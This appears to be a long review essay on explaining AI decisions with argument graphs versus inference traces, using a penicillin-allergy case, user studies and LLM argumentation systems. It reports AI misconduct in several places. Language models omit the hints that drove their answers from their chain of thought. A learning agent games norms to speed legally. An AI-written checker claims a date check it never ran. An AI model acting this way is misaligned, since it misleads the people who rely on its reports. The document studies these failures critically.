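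These considerations make the claim plausible but don't establish it. Mercier and Sperber's theory is about people arguing with each other in ordinary language, which is not much like reading a diagram with arrows. It also implies that people favour decisions that are easy to justify, whether or not they are good ones. Brevity and conversation aren't unique to arguments either. XPLAIN shortened its explanations by skipping record-keeping steps, and MYCIN answered WHY and HOW questions from a trace.

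### Auditors and an expert system

*The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) reports a study that came close to testing arguments against traces. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the output of a simulated expert system for auditing. The system gave three kinds of explanation, based on a theoretical model of argument. A trace listed the steps of inference, a justification gave the rationale behind them, and a strategy explanation described the overall plan. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their beliefs about the system's conclusions the most.

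This fits Clancey's complaint that a trace without the rationale for its rules omits what users need. It is weaker evidence for formal argumentation, because a justification in this sense is a reason in favour of a step, such as the fact that tetracycline discolours children's teeth. It doesn't need counterarguments, and a program could add it to a trace.

The study also measured acceptance, and an auditor can accept a conclusion without understanding how the system reached it. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions depend on judgment, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. A convincing explanation of a wrong answer would do the most harm in those fields, because users are unlikely to discover the error.

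A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that users' acceptance may depend on justifications. Including justifications even affected ratings of things that were the same without them, such as how easy the system was to use. Users seem to have formed a general impression of the system that influenced all their ratings. If so, a high rating for clarity is poor evidence that an explanation was clear.

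The dissertation also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request. Even one extra keystroke may have affected whether people looked at an explanation. This is a problem for explanation by dialogue, because a doctor who does not think to ask about allergies will not hear about the old note.

### A dialogue against a single reason

In *An empirical evaluation of argumentation in explaining inconsistency tolerant query answering*, Hecham, Arioua and colleagues measured understanding instead of acceptance. They gave students short sets of invented statements that contradicted each other. One set said that an animal called Jude is a snake and a puma, that every snake wears sunglasses, that every puma wears running shoes, and that no animal can be both a snake and a puma.

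Classical logic doesn't help here, because anything follows from a contradiction. The method in the study finds every maximal consistent subset of the facts and adds whatever follows from each. It answers "yes" to a question only if that answer holds in every subset. In this case, Jude is a snake in one subset and a puma in the other. She wears sunglasses only in the first, so the answer to "Does Jude wear sunglasses?" is no. In Dung's theory, a "yes" requires an argument that belongs to every preferred extension.

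Each student saw a question, its answer and one of two explanations. The one-shot explanation gave a single reason: "No, because Jude is a puma". The alternative was a written dialogue in which Alice objects that Jude is a snake and therefore wears sunglasses. Bob replies that Jude is a puma and that she can't be both. The student then answered a new question about the same statements, such as whether Jude wears running shoes. (The answer is again no.)

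The dialogue made no difference in the first experiment, which had 84 participants. Some students objected to Bob's claim that Jude was a puma, since she could just as well be a snake. Hecham and colleagues changed the line to "Jude is possibly a puma" and ran a second experiment with 38 new students.

| Experiment | Correct after one-shot explanation | Correct after dialogue | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
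| First | 69.3% (41 students) | 67.1% (43 students) | 0.65 |
| Second, with "possibly" | 58.5% (21 students) | 77.3% (17 students) | 0.001 |

Speed did not differ significantly in either experiment. Hecham and colleagues conclude that dialogue is more effective as long as it makes the explainer's intent clear.

That conclusion may be too strong, because "possibly" was not the only change. Bob's final reply also gained a sentence explaining that when two conflicting facts are both possible, the cautious answer about the sunglasses is no. That sentence, which the one-shot explanation did not include, nearly states the rule that students needed for the next question. The students may have benefited from the extra information rather than from the dialogue.

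The one-shot group also scored almost 11 points lower than the one-shot group in the first experiment, although only the dialogue had changed between the experiments. Four of the seven test questions had the answer "no", so a student who always answered "no" would have scored 57%, about the same as the second one-shot group. The new dialogue's lead is 19 points over that group but only 8 over the first one-shot group.

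Neither explanation was a trace. The one-shot explanation was an argument without its intermediate steps, and the students read the dialogue without being able to ask questions. In the interactive version of the method, a user can ask the program to clarify an argument, and the program then lists the facts and rules that lead from the premises to the conclusion. That list is effectively a short trace, so if an interactive dialogue did help people, the traces in it might be part of the reason.

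### Do people accept the arguments that the theory accepts?

An argument graph is a poor explanation if its readers draw different conclusions from it than the program does. Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, tested this with the same pattern of attacks as the penicillin case. Here is one of their examples:

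- **A:** The battery of Alex's car is not working, so the car will halt.
- **B:** The battery was changed today, so it is working.
- **C:** The garage was closed today, so the battery was not changed.

Twenty people in Dubai rated their confidence in A's conclusion on a scale from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Across six such examples, their average rating was 5.9 when they saw A alone, 4.0 when they saw A and B, and 5.2 when they saw all three. They treated C as a defence of A, in line with all the standard definitions. However, their confidence did not fully recover, whereas the labelling procedure makes A IN both when A is alone and when C defeats B. A graded method such as DF-QuAD is closer to the ratings, since it restored most but not all of A's strength in the penicillin case.

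Rahwan and colleagues suggest that seeing one objection may prompt people to consider others. Another possibility is that C made B doubtful without refuting it, so it would be reasonable for B to keep some of its force against A. When the researchers checked their materials with a separate group of 18 people, C lowered confidence in B's conclusion only from 5.1 to 4.1, near the middle of the scale.

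*New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, by Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen, reports an online repeat of the study with 130 volunteers, of whom 103 finished. The average rating was 5.61 for A alone and 5.21 with all three arguments, so the recovery was again incomplete. A second group saw all three arguments at once and gave a similar rating, 5.12, which counts against the idea that an unexpected objection breaks people's trust. A third group first read the general rules behind each example, such as that a car halts if its battery isn't working. Their ratings were higher than the first group's, both for A alone and with all three arguments, but the drop remained.

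The standard definitions disagree about more complicated patterns, such as the one with the patient who needs a check-up whichever drug the doctor chooses. In this pattern, called floating reinstatement, C and D attack each other, both attack B, and B attacks A. A belongs to every preferred extension but not to the grounded one. In a second study, with 47 participants, Rahwan and colleagues found that this pattern restored confidence in A as much as a single defender did.

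In *Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics*, Cramer and Guillaume (2018) tested 130 students at the University of Luxembourg. Each student judged the arguments alone, discussed them in a small group and then gave a final individual answer. Discussion improves people's performance on logic puzzles, so these results show what people conclude under good conditions. In one example, an encyclopaedia states that a substance is an enzyme and a later article denies it. Two newer studies correct the article but disagree about whether the enzyme is biologically active. Students overwhelmingly accepted that the substance is an enzyme, although most were undecided about the two newer studies.

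The study also included three arguments that attack one another in a ring. Each also attacks B, and B attacks A. Preferred extensions give a different result here from a newer kind called CF2, which does not require an accepted argument to have a defence against every attack. The only preferred extension is empty, while CF2 gives three extensions, each containing A and one argument from the ring. The definitions disagree on A and B, and the table gives the percentage of answers about these two arguments that each definition predicted correctly.

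| Pattern and subject | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating reinstatement, science | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Floating reinstatement, mathematics | 2.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Floating reinstatement, news | 27.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Ring of three, science | 12% | 12% | 56% |

The news examples probably did worse because of what the students already believed. In one, the conclusion was that Donald Trump had shot a lion, and some students may have rejected this as implausible regardless of the other arguments.

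Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks*, avoided this problem by using a fictional island, whose islanders tell a visitor where treasure is buried and which other islanders not to trust. Sixty-one students judged arguments from graphs of three to eight arguments, using both the text and a diagram. This time, the grounded extension and CF2 each predicted about 75% of the answers, compared with 68% for preferred extensions.

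These averages combine students who used two different strategies. Twenty-two students seem to have chosen "undecided" whenever they saw a reason for doubt. The grounded extension leaves 48 of the 60 arguments undecided, so this simple strategy matches it well. Another 27 students put in more effort, and CF2 predicted their answers best, at 80%.

The remaining 12 students, about a fifth of the sample, often gave answers that broke rules common to all the definitions, for example by accepting both an argument and its attacker. They had a diagram, had seen worked examples and had discussed the arguments with others. A doctor reading a graph alone on a busy ward would have at most the diagram.

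People therefore seem to follow a short chain of attacks much as Dung's theory does, which is encouraging for the penicillin case. Loops of attacks are harder. The grounded extension is the easiest to compute and the most cautious, but an agent that used it would not recommend the check-up for the patient with high blood pressure, and many users would think the agent had overlooked something obvious.

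The definition that best predicts people's answers isn't necessarily the one designers should adopt. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues point out that people are poor at reasoning about probability, yet few researchers see this as an objection to probability theory. They suggest that a theory of good reasoning should use concepts that come naturally to people, even if people don't always reason as it recommends. On this view, the experiments can support using arguments in explanations without settling which arguments a program should accept.

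### Readers may see a different graph

In all these studies, the researchers decided which arguments attacked which, but readers may not agree. In the car example, B's conclusion is that the battery is working and A's premise is that it isn't. Rahwan and colleagues intended B to attack A and not the reverse. When Cramer and Guillaume asked people about these examples in pilot studies, only 17% of students and 44% of experts in argumentation saw the attacks as one-way. Most thought the arguments attacked each other. If the participants in the original study also saw the attacks as mutual, their reduced confidence in A may be consistent with the theory, because A is then no longer in the grounded extension.

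Polberg and Hunter (2017), in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, asked people directly which relations they saw between statements. Participants recruited online read a conversation about flu vaccines in five stages. In one conversation, the first speaker argues that hospital staff can wear masks instead of being vaccinated, because the virus travels through the air. The second replies that it also spreads by touch. At each stage, participants rated how far they agreed with every statement, gave their reasons, and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another. The results cover 80 sets of answers from 69 people. Almost as many sets did not qualify, so the sample leans towards attentive readers with good English.

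Even so, participants saw different relations between the statements, and not always the intended ones. Some could tell that two statements were related but not how. Participants also saw statements as supporting each other, which a graph showing only attacks could not represent. They relied on their own knowledge without always mentioning it, and correct new information did not necessarily change their minds. Polberg and Hunter describe the study as exploratory and its results as indicative.

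A doctor could easily misread the penicillin case this way by taking argument C, which only sets the old note aside, as proof that the patient has no allergy. The advice would be the same on either reading, so nobody would notice the mistake until a later decision depended on the difference.

### Understanding, trust and preference

None of these experiments gave one group a trace and another group an argument for the same conclusion, and then tested what each group understood. Ye and Johnson compared traces with something like arguments but measured acceptance. Hecham and colleagues measured understanding but compared two ways of presenting arguments. The studies of people's judgments used only arguments.

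None of them included justification terms either. A fair test of terms would have to separate their notation from their content. Few doctors could read the term r1·lab, but the same term written as "the laboratory report, together with the rule for treating this infection" might be as clear as any argument.

The format of an explanation seems to matter a great deal in medicine. In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that format affects how well patients and physicians understand explanations and how much they trust them. They count this in favour of argumentation, because a program can present the same arguments in different formats to suit different users. But if format has such a large effect, a well-designed proof trace might be easier to follow than a badly designed argument graph.

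Vasileiou and colleagues also want users to be able to change the graph. In their example, a program recommends a drug and a physician adds an argument that the patient has a condition that rules it out. The program recalculates and may withdraw its recommendation. With a trace, the physician would have to work out which fact or rule to correct before running the program again. Vasileiou and colleagues leave the benefits of their proposal to future evaluation, and ask whether inspecting and correcting the arguments would take longer than working without the program, and how easily people would find its mistakes.

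Measuring trust cannot replace such tests, because people can trust an explanation more when it tells them less. In Rahwan and colleagues' first study, participants were more confident in A's conclusion when they saw A alone than when they saw it with an objection and a reply. Similarly, a doctor who sees only "T, therefore P" may trust the penicillin advice more than a doctor who also sees the old note and the later allergy test, even though the second knows more about the case. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that a program arguing with people may do better not to reveal an objection, even one it can answer. That may help it win an argument, but a medical adviser that followed this advice would hide the allergy note.

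Designers who treat trust as the goal could easily make this mistake. For example, *Recommendation Agents for Electronic Commerce* (Wang and Benbasat, 2007) proposed explanations as a way to increase shoppers' trust in programs that recommend products. More trust is an improvement only if the recommendations are trustworthy. Vasileiou and colleagues warn that an agent has to communicate how strong its arguments are without encouraging over-reliance or needless scepticism.

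A better experiment would therefore include wrong advice. Suppose the negative allergy test in the penicillin case belongs to another patient with the same surname, and the date of birth on the report shows this. Some doctors would get the case as a trace, others as justification terms put into words, and others as an argument graph, with the same facts in each. The researchers would count how many doctors in each group noticed the error, and how many accepted the advice in a matching case with no error. If they measured only trust, a format that persuaded every doctor to prescribe penicillin in both cases would score best.

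## Can these methods explain a language model or another learned system?

The penicillin agent works from facts and rules that somebody wrote down, and a trace, a term or an argument can refer to them. A language model has no such list. It learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it computes each answer with billions of numbers, few of which correspond to anything a doctor would call a reason. Researchers can attach an argument graph to a learned system in three ways, and each must meet a different condition to count as faithful.

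| Design | What the graph does | What a faithful explanation would require |
|---|---|---|
| Computing graph | The system calculates its answer from the graph. | Nothing outside the graph affects the answer. |
| Extracted graph | A program builds the graph from text that the model wrote. | The graph matches the text, and the text reports what produced the answer. |
| Surrogate graph | The graph imitates the model from outside. | The graph gives the model's answers for the model's reasons, even on unusual inputs. |

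### Arguments that a language model writes and scores

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, use a computing graph to decide whether a claim is true. Their method has three steps:

1. The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, or returns nothing if it finds no valid argument. A deeper version repeats this for each of the two arguments, which gives a graph of seven arguments, counting the claim.
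2. In a separate prompt, the model rates how good a case each argument makes, from 0% to 100%. These ratings become the base scores. The claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own confidence in it.
3. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's final strength, and the system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

One of the paper's examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model Mixtral answers "false" when asked directly. With the argumentative method, it writes a supporting argument that Kepler's works were controversial, which it scores at 0.85, and an attacking argument about the lack of precise historical records, which it scores at 0.70. The claim's final score is 0.75, so the system answers "true". But because the two arguments' scores are close, they would raise a neutral claim only from 0.5 to 0.575. To reach 0.75, the claim must have started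 at about 0.7, so the system would have answered "true" without either argument.

The accuracy figures follow the same pattern. Each test has 500 claims, half of them true. "Chain of thought" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each graph here has one supporting argument and one attacking argument.

| Claims and model | Direct question | Confidence rating alone | Chain of thought | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, claim starts at model's confidence |
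|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o mini | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Medical exams, GPT-4o mini | 74% | 71% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| Medical exams, GPT-4o | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably with chain of thought, which is fair for the last column. However, the accuracies in that column are within two points of those from the model's confidence rating alone. When the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy falls by seven to nine points. In these tests, the most accurate version of the method got much of its accuracy from the confidence rating, which appears in the graph without any reasons to support it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may write and score arguments better.

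Unlike a direct answer, the graph gives users a predictable way to object. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument that directly or indirectly favours the claim, or raising the score of an existing one, never lowers the claim's strength. The reverse holds for arguments against the claim. In one case, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. Cutting that score to 0.5, as a user who spotted the argument's fallacy could do, changed the answer to "true". The theorem guarantees only the direction of the change, so a mistaken user can just as easily push the answer the wrong way.

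*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turns the method into a website. Users can change an argument's score with a slider, add their own arguments or upload documents for the model to draw on. The website limits graphs to two layers of arguments to avoid overloading users. The initial scores still come from asking the language model.

### Arguments from retrieved documents

Many systems give a language model documents to read before it answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. It can backfire when the documents are irrelevant or contradict each other. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, have the language model sort the documents and leave the verdict to a calculation:

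1. A search program finds five or ten passages related to the claim. The claim and each passage become arguments with a base score of 0.5.
2. The language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The system discards the irrelevant ones.
3. The model lists which of the remaining passages support or contradict one another. These links run in both directions.
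4. The quadratic energy formula updates all the strengths repeatedly until they settle.
5. The system answers "true" if the claim's strength is at least 0.5.

The tests paired health claims with passages from Wikipedia, and claims by US presidential candidates with passages from Reddit. The methods that use documents were given ten passages per claim.

| Method | Health, GPT-3.5 | Health, GPT-4.1 mini | Politics, GPT-3.5 | Politics, GPT-4.1 mini |
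|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 82.6% | 83.8% | 76.8% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 73.5% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Retrieval with chain of thought | 61.8% | 64.7% | 61.8% | 71.9% |
| ArgRAG | 83.8% | 89.8% | 80.4% | 80.4% |

ArgRAG has a large lead over ordinary retrieval, partly because ordinary retrieval did worse than using no documents. ArgRAG leads the model without documents by 1 to 8 points. Some of its advantage may come from outside the graph. If the model labels every passage irrelevant, the system prompts the model without documents and returns that answer. These answers come without an argument, so users need to know which kind of answer they are reading.

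For the others, ArgRAG can produce a one-line explanation that the system accepts the claim because of its strongest supporter, despite its strongest attacker. Users can change a passage's score or correct its label. In one example, a user who trusts one study less and another more sets their scores to 0.1 and 0.9. The claim's score then drops to 0.46, so the system rejects it. Zhu and colleagues found that equal starting scores gave better accuracy than scores from the search program. But with equal scores, a careful trial and an anonymous post start with the same weight unless someone changes it.

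### The opacity moves to the inputs

Suppose a language model reads the penicillin patient's file and builds the graph. It might label the negative allergy test irrelevant, or score the old note 0.9 and the later test 0.3. Either choice could reverse the advice, and the doctor would see the choice but not what led the model to make it. The graph faithfully explains how the arguments lead to the advice, but it doesn't explain how the model got those arguments from the file. A model already biased towards one answer could also write and score the arguments to support it, and a correct calculation would still carry that bias into the advice.

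This is still better than an answer alone, because the doctor can check each listed argument against the file. Vasileiou and colleagues propose that every argument should include a pointer to the passage it came from, so that unsupported arguments are easy to spot, though pointers don't help with arguments the model left out. They also cite evidence that language models handle single argumentation tasks well but do worse when one task feeds into the next, because early errors carry forward.

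### Judging a learning agent by argument

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses the graph to judge a learned system's actions rather than to compute them. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and without other guidance it will do whatever earns one. Alcaraz therefore adds advisors that represent people with a stake in the agent's behaviour, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors put forward arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument may set the norm aside, and another may defeat that exception and restore the norm, as in the penicillin case. The resulting verdict on the agent's action is then used in its training.

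The graph can faithfully explain why the supervisor counted an action as a violation, but not why the agent took the action, because that depends on what the agent has learned. Alcaraz describes a problem called norm avoidance, in which the agent learns to game the norms. For example, a self-driving taxi that may break the speed limit when it carries a sick passenger might learn to look for sick passengers so that it can speed. The supervisor would correctly find no violation each time, but its verdicts wouldn't reveal this strategy.

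Someone also has to supply the arguments, which is a lot of work when exceptions have their own exceptions. Alcaraz therefore developed an algorithm that infers the arguments from the advisors' decisions. The inferred graph is then a surrogate for the advisors and has the same risks as other surrogates.

### Graphs that imitate a model from outside

Surrogates are common in explainable AI. LIME, for example, builds a simple model that approximates a complicated one around a particular case. An argument graph can also serve as a surrogate, with arguments that represent the inputs and links that reproduce their influence on the output.

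Two systems can agree on nearly every case for different reasons. An argumentation graph might match a learned system's penicillin advice for 98 of every 100 patients, but if old allergy notes are rare, the mismatches could be exactly the patients who have one. Even if the two agreed on all 100, their reasons could still differ. If every allergy note in the hospital's records was on a yellow form, the learned system might be responding to the form's color, while the graph has an argument about the allergy. To tell the difference, someone would have to put an allergy note on a white form and compare the answers.

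A graph taken from the model's own structure avoids this guesswork. Yin and colleagues built one for the small network in which they had planted a racial bias. But a graph with an argument for every component of a large language model would be no easier to read than the model.

### Extracting a graph from a model's text

Language models also write reasons in ordinary prose, which a program can convert into a graph. *The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2025) does this for risk assessments. A team of language-model agents, each with its own expertise, writes a report on what could go wrong with a project. A second model marks the passages that state a claim or a premise. A third classifies each pair of marked passages by whether one supports the other, attacks it or does neither. A solver then finds which claims can be accepted together. Users can add a list of known facts,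 and the system reports any claim that a fact attacks and sends it back to the agents for revision.

The paper reports a macro F1 score of 94.44 out of 100 on a standard collection of student essays. Macro F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. The labels mark where an argumentative passage starts, continues and ends, so the score measures how well the model finds the boundaries of these passages. When a passage counts only if both boundaries are exactly right, the score is 86.97.

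Neither number measures faithfulness, because the test involves no AI decision to explain. Students wrote the essays, and human annotators marked the passages. If a text were misleading about a system's reasons, the graph made from it would be misleading too, even if the program had a perfect score.

Finding the links is harder than finding the passages. On a collection of about 290 short texts, the best model scored 0.81 out of 1 at distinguishing support, attack and no relation. For their system, Cakar and Kristensson chose a much smaller model that scored almost as well overall but found only about 70% of the attacks. The penicillin case depends on two attacks, B's on A and C's on B. If the smaller model found each with that probability, independently of the other, it would find both less than half the time. Missing only C's attack on B would leave the warning undefeated and reverse the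 advice.

To test the fact-checking, Cakar and Kristensson hand-picked statements from a report and planted facts that contradicted them. The system found the contradictions. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how many errors it would catch in a report that hadn't been prepared for the test.

### Chain of thought as an inference trace

Even a perfectly extracted graph explains a model's answer only if the text accurately describes how the model reached it. Chain of thought is the closest thing a language model has to an inference trace, since it lists steps in order and ends in the answer. But a MYCIN log records rules as they fire, whereas a chain of thought is more output from the same network. The model reads its earlier words as it continues, so the text can influence the answer, but other factors can do so without going through the text.

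Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer by asking a question twice, once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

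In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding anything to the prompts to bias the answers. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, in a separate prompt, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time, which suggests that they leaned towards "yes" for a reason the arguments did not mention. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on.

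Claude and DeepSeek R1 score poorly in one study and nearly perfectly in the other because the studies measure different things. The study with hints tests whether a model discloses an influence that the researchers know about, while reversed questions detect a bias only if it is strong enough to make the model contradict itself. A single figure for how faithful chain of thought is would therefore mean little. Newer models have also replaced the ones used in both studies.

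In the penicillin case, suppose the file also contains a remark that the senior consultant prefers penicillin. A language model might recommend penicillin because of that remark but write a chain of thought about the infection test and the negative allergy test. A program could correctly extract arguments A, B and C from that text. The resulting graph would be identical to the original agent's and would omit the remark that led to the recommendation.

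### Evidence that others can check

In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher respond by proposing that an AI system deliver each answer with evidence that someone else can check without trusting the system. The kind of evidence depends on the field. They don't rely on the model's account of itself, and they cite research showing that models can generate false denials of having used certain information.

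Their mathematical example is whether 474,397,531 is prime. Claude first answers "yes" after running a short program. Pressed for something a sceptic could verify, it produces a Pratt certificate, which rests on this factorisation:

474,397,530 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³

Write N for the number in question, so that this is N − 1. The certificate also supplies a number a, here 46,305,020, for which

- aᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and
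- a raised to the power (N − 1)/p does not, for p = 2, 3, 5 or 251.

Together these facts mean that the powers of a produce N − 1 different remainders, none of which shares a factor with N, and this is possible only if N is prime. Finding the factorisation and the number a may take work, but checking them takes only routine arithmetic. Finally, Claude writes the whole argument for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Readers can then establish that N is prime without knowing how Claude found the proof.

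Legal questions have no such end point, so for them the evidence is an argument graph. The example is *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer*, a US Supreme Court case about whether a disability-rights campaigner could sue a hotel over its website without intending to stay there. The AI extracts 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 supports from 164 pages of legal briefs, with references to the sources. A lawyer can look up each cited passage and dispute each link.

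The example also shows how weak a check can be when the system being checked writes it. The AI writes a short program to test the graph. The program confirms that every link joins two existing arguments. It then reports that it has verified the order of the arguments in time, although it never compares dates. Bowers and Ludäscher invite readers to judge whether the program can be trusted. The AI also calls the case close because 19 arguments favour the hotel and 21 favour the campaigner, but those totals are just the number of arguments it took from each side's briefs. Lean is a more reliable check because people built and tested it independently of the AI.

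### Is a good argument enough?

Cakar and Kristensson argue more broadly that AI systems should be judged by reasoning that can be verified, rather than by observing their internal processes. Nobody can observe the neural processes behind another person's decision either, yet society functions because people demand arguments and evidence and judge those instead.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, makes a similar case about credit scoring and calls the approach "justifiable AI". A typical technical explanation for a rejected applicant might be that being 55 contributed 40% towards the refusal, or that the bank would have lent to someone of 50. Górski cites studies in which lawyers found such explanations alien to the way they work. Many tools also use a surrogate model to produce the explanation, so it may not match the underlying model. EU consumer credit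 law entitles applicants to a clear explanation of an automated assessment, including its logic, significance and effects. Górski argues that only a justification meets this requirement, and that it must contain the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and a chain of argument connecting them to the decision. The applicant can then contest a particular step in the argument.

A judge's intuitions and moods affect the decision, but nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. A judge who relies on an expert must still give reasons, and cannot simply report that the expert decided. Górski thinks the same should apply to a bank that relies on a scoring program. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, reach a compatible conclusion from the EU's data protection and AI laws. They argue that formal argumentation fits the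 law best because legal conclusions are open to challenge and depend on values.

The opposing view is that a good justification can hide the real cause of a decision. Górski notes that neutral-looking data can stand in for race or gender in a credit score. Suppose a scoring program rejects an applicant because of such data, and a language model then writes a justification based on the applicant's income and debts. The justification may be accurate and logically sound, yet the applicant could pay off the debts, apply again and still be refused. Górski concedes that language models can write "seemingly convincing" justifications and also invent facts, and proposes supporting them with a layer of expert-written rules. Those rules could keep the justification accurate about the law and the applicant, but they would not make the scoring program base its decisions on the reasons given.

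The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a real example of such a hidden cause. According to Prajescu and Confalonieri, an algorithm that the tax authorities used to look for fraud was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. A well-argued letter to each family would not have revealed this pattern, which appears only when someone compares how the algorithm treats different groups.

The comparison with people also proves less than it seems to. People do question the motives behind an argument when they have grounds for suspicion. A judge with a financial interest in a case has to step aside, however good the written judgment would have been. People also need effort to produce reasons, and they lose credibility if they change them to suit each occasion, but a language model can argue either side on request in seconds. Freedman and colleagues' method depends on this ability, since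 it asks the same model for the best case for and against every claim. A model's ability to produce a good argument for its decision is therefore weak evidence that the argument played any part in the decision.

How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A valid proof is enough to show that a number is prime, whatever produced the proof. For a single prescription, a doctor who has checked the infection test, the old note and the later test may not need to know what influenced the model. A hospital deciding whether to use the model for its next thousand patients does need to know, because a consultant's remark might influence the model again when the medical evidence contradicts the remark.

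One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change a single factor and run the system again. A bank could change only an applicant's nationality, and a hospital could delete a consultant's remark from the input. If the decision changes and the explanation didn't mention that factor, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it is well argued. This test is limited to factors that someone thinks to change.

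A tool that translated the network's internal activity into text could suggest which factors to test. If the translation mentioned the consultant's remark, the hospital would know to delete that remark in its test. But the translation would also be fluent text about a hidden process and could be inaccurate, so the hospital would still need to run the test.
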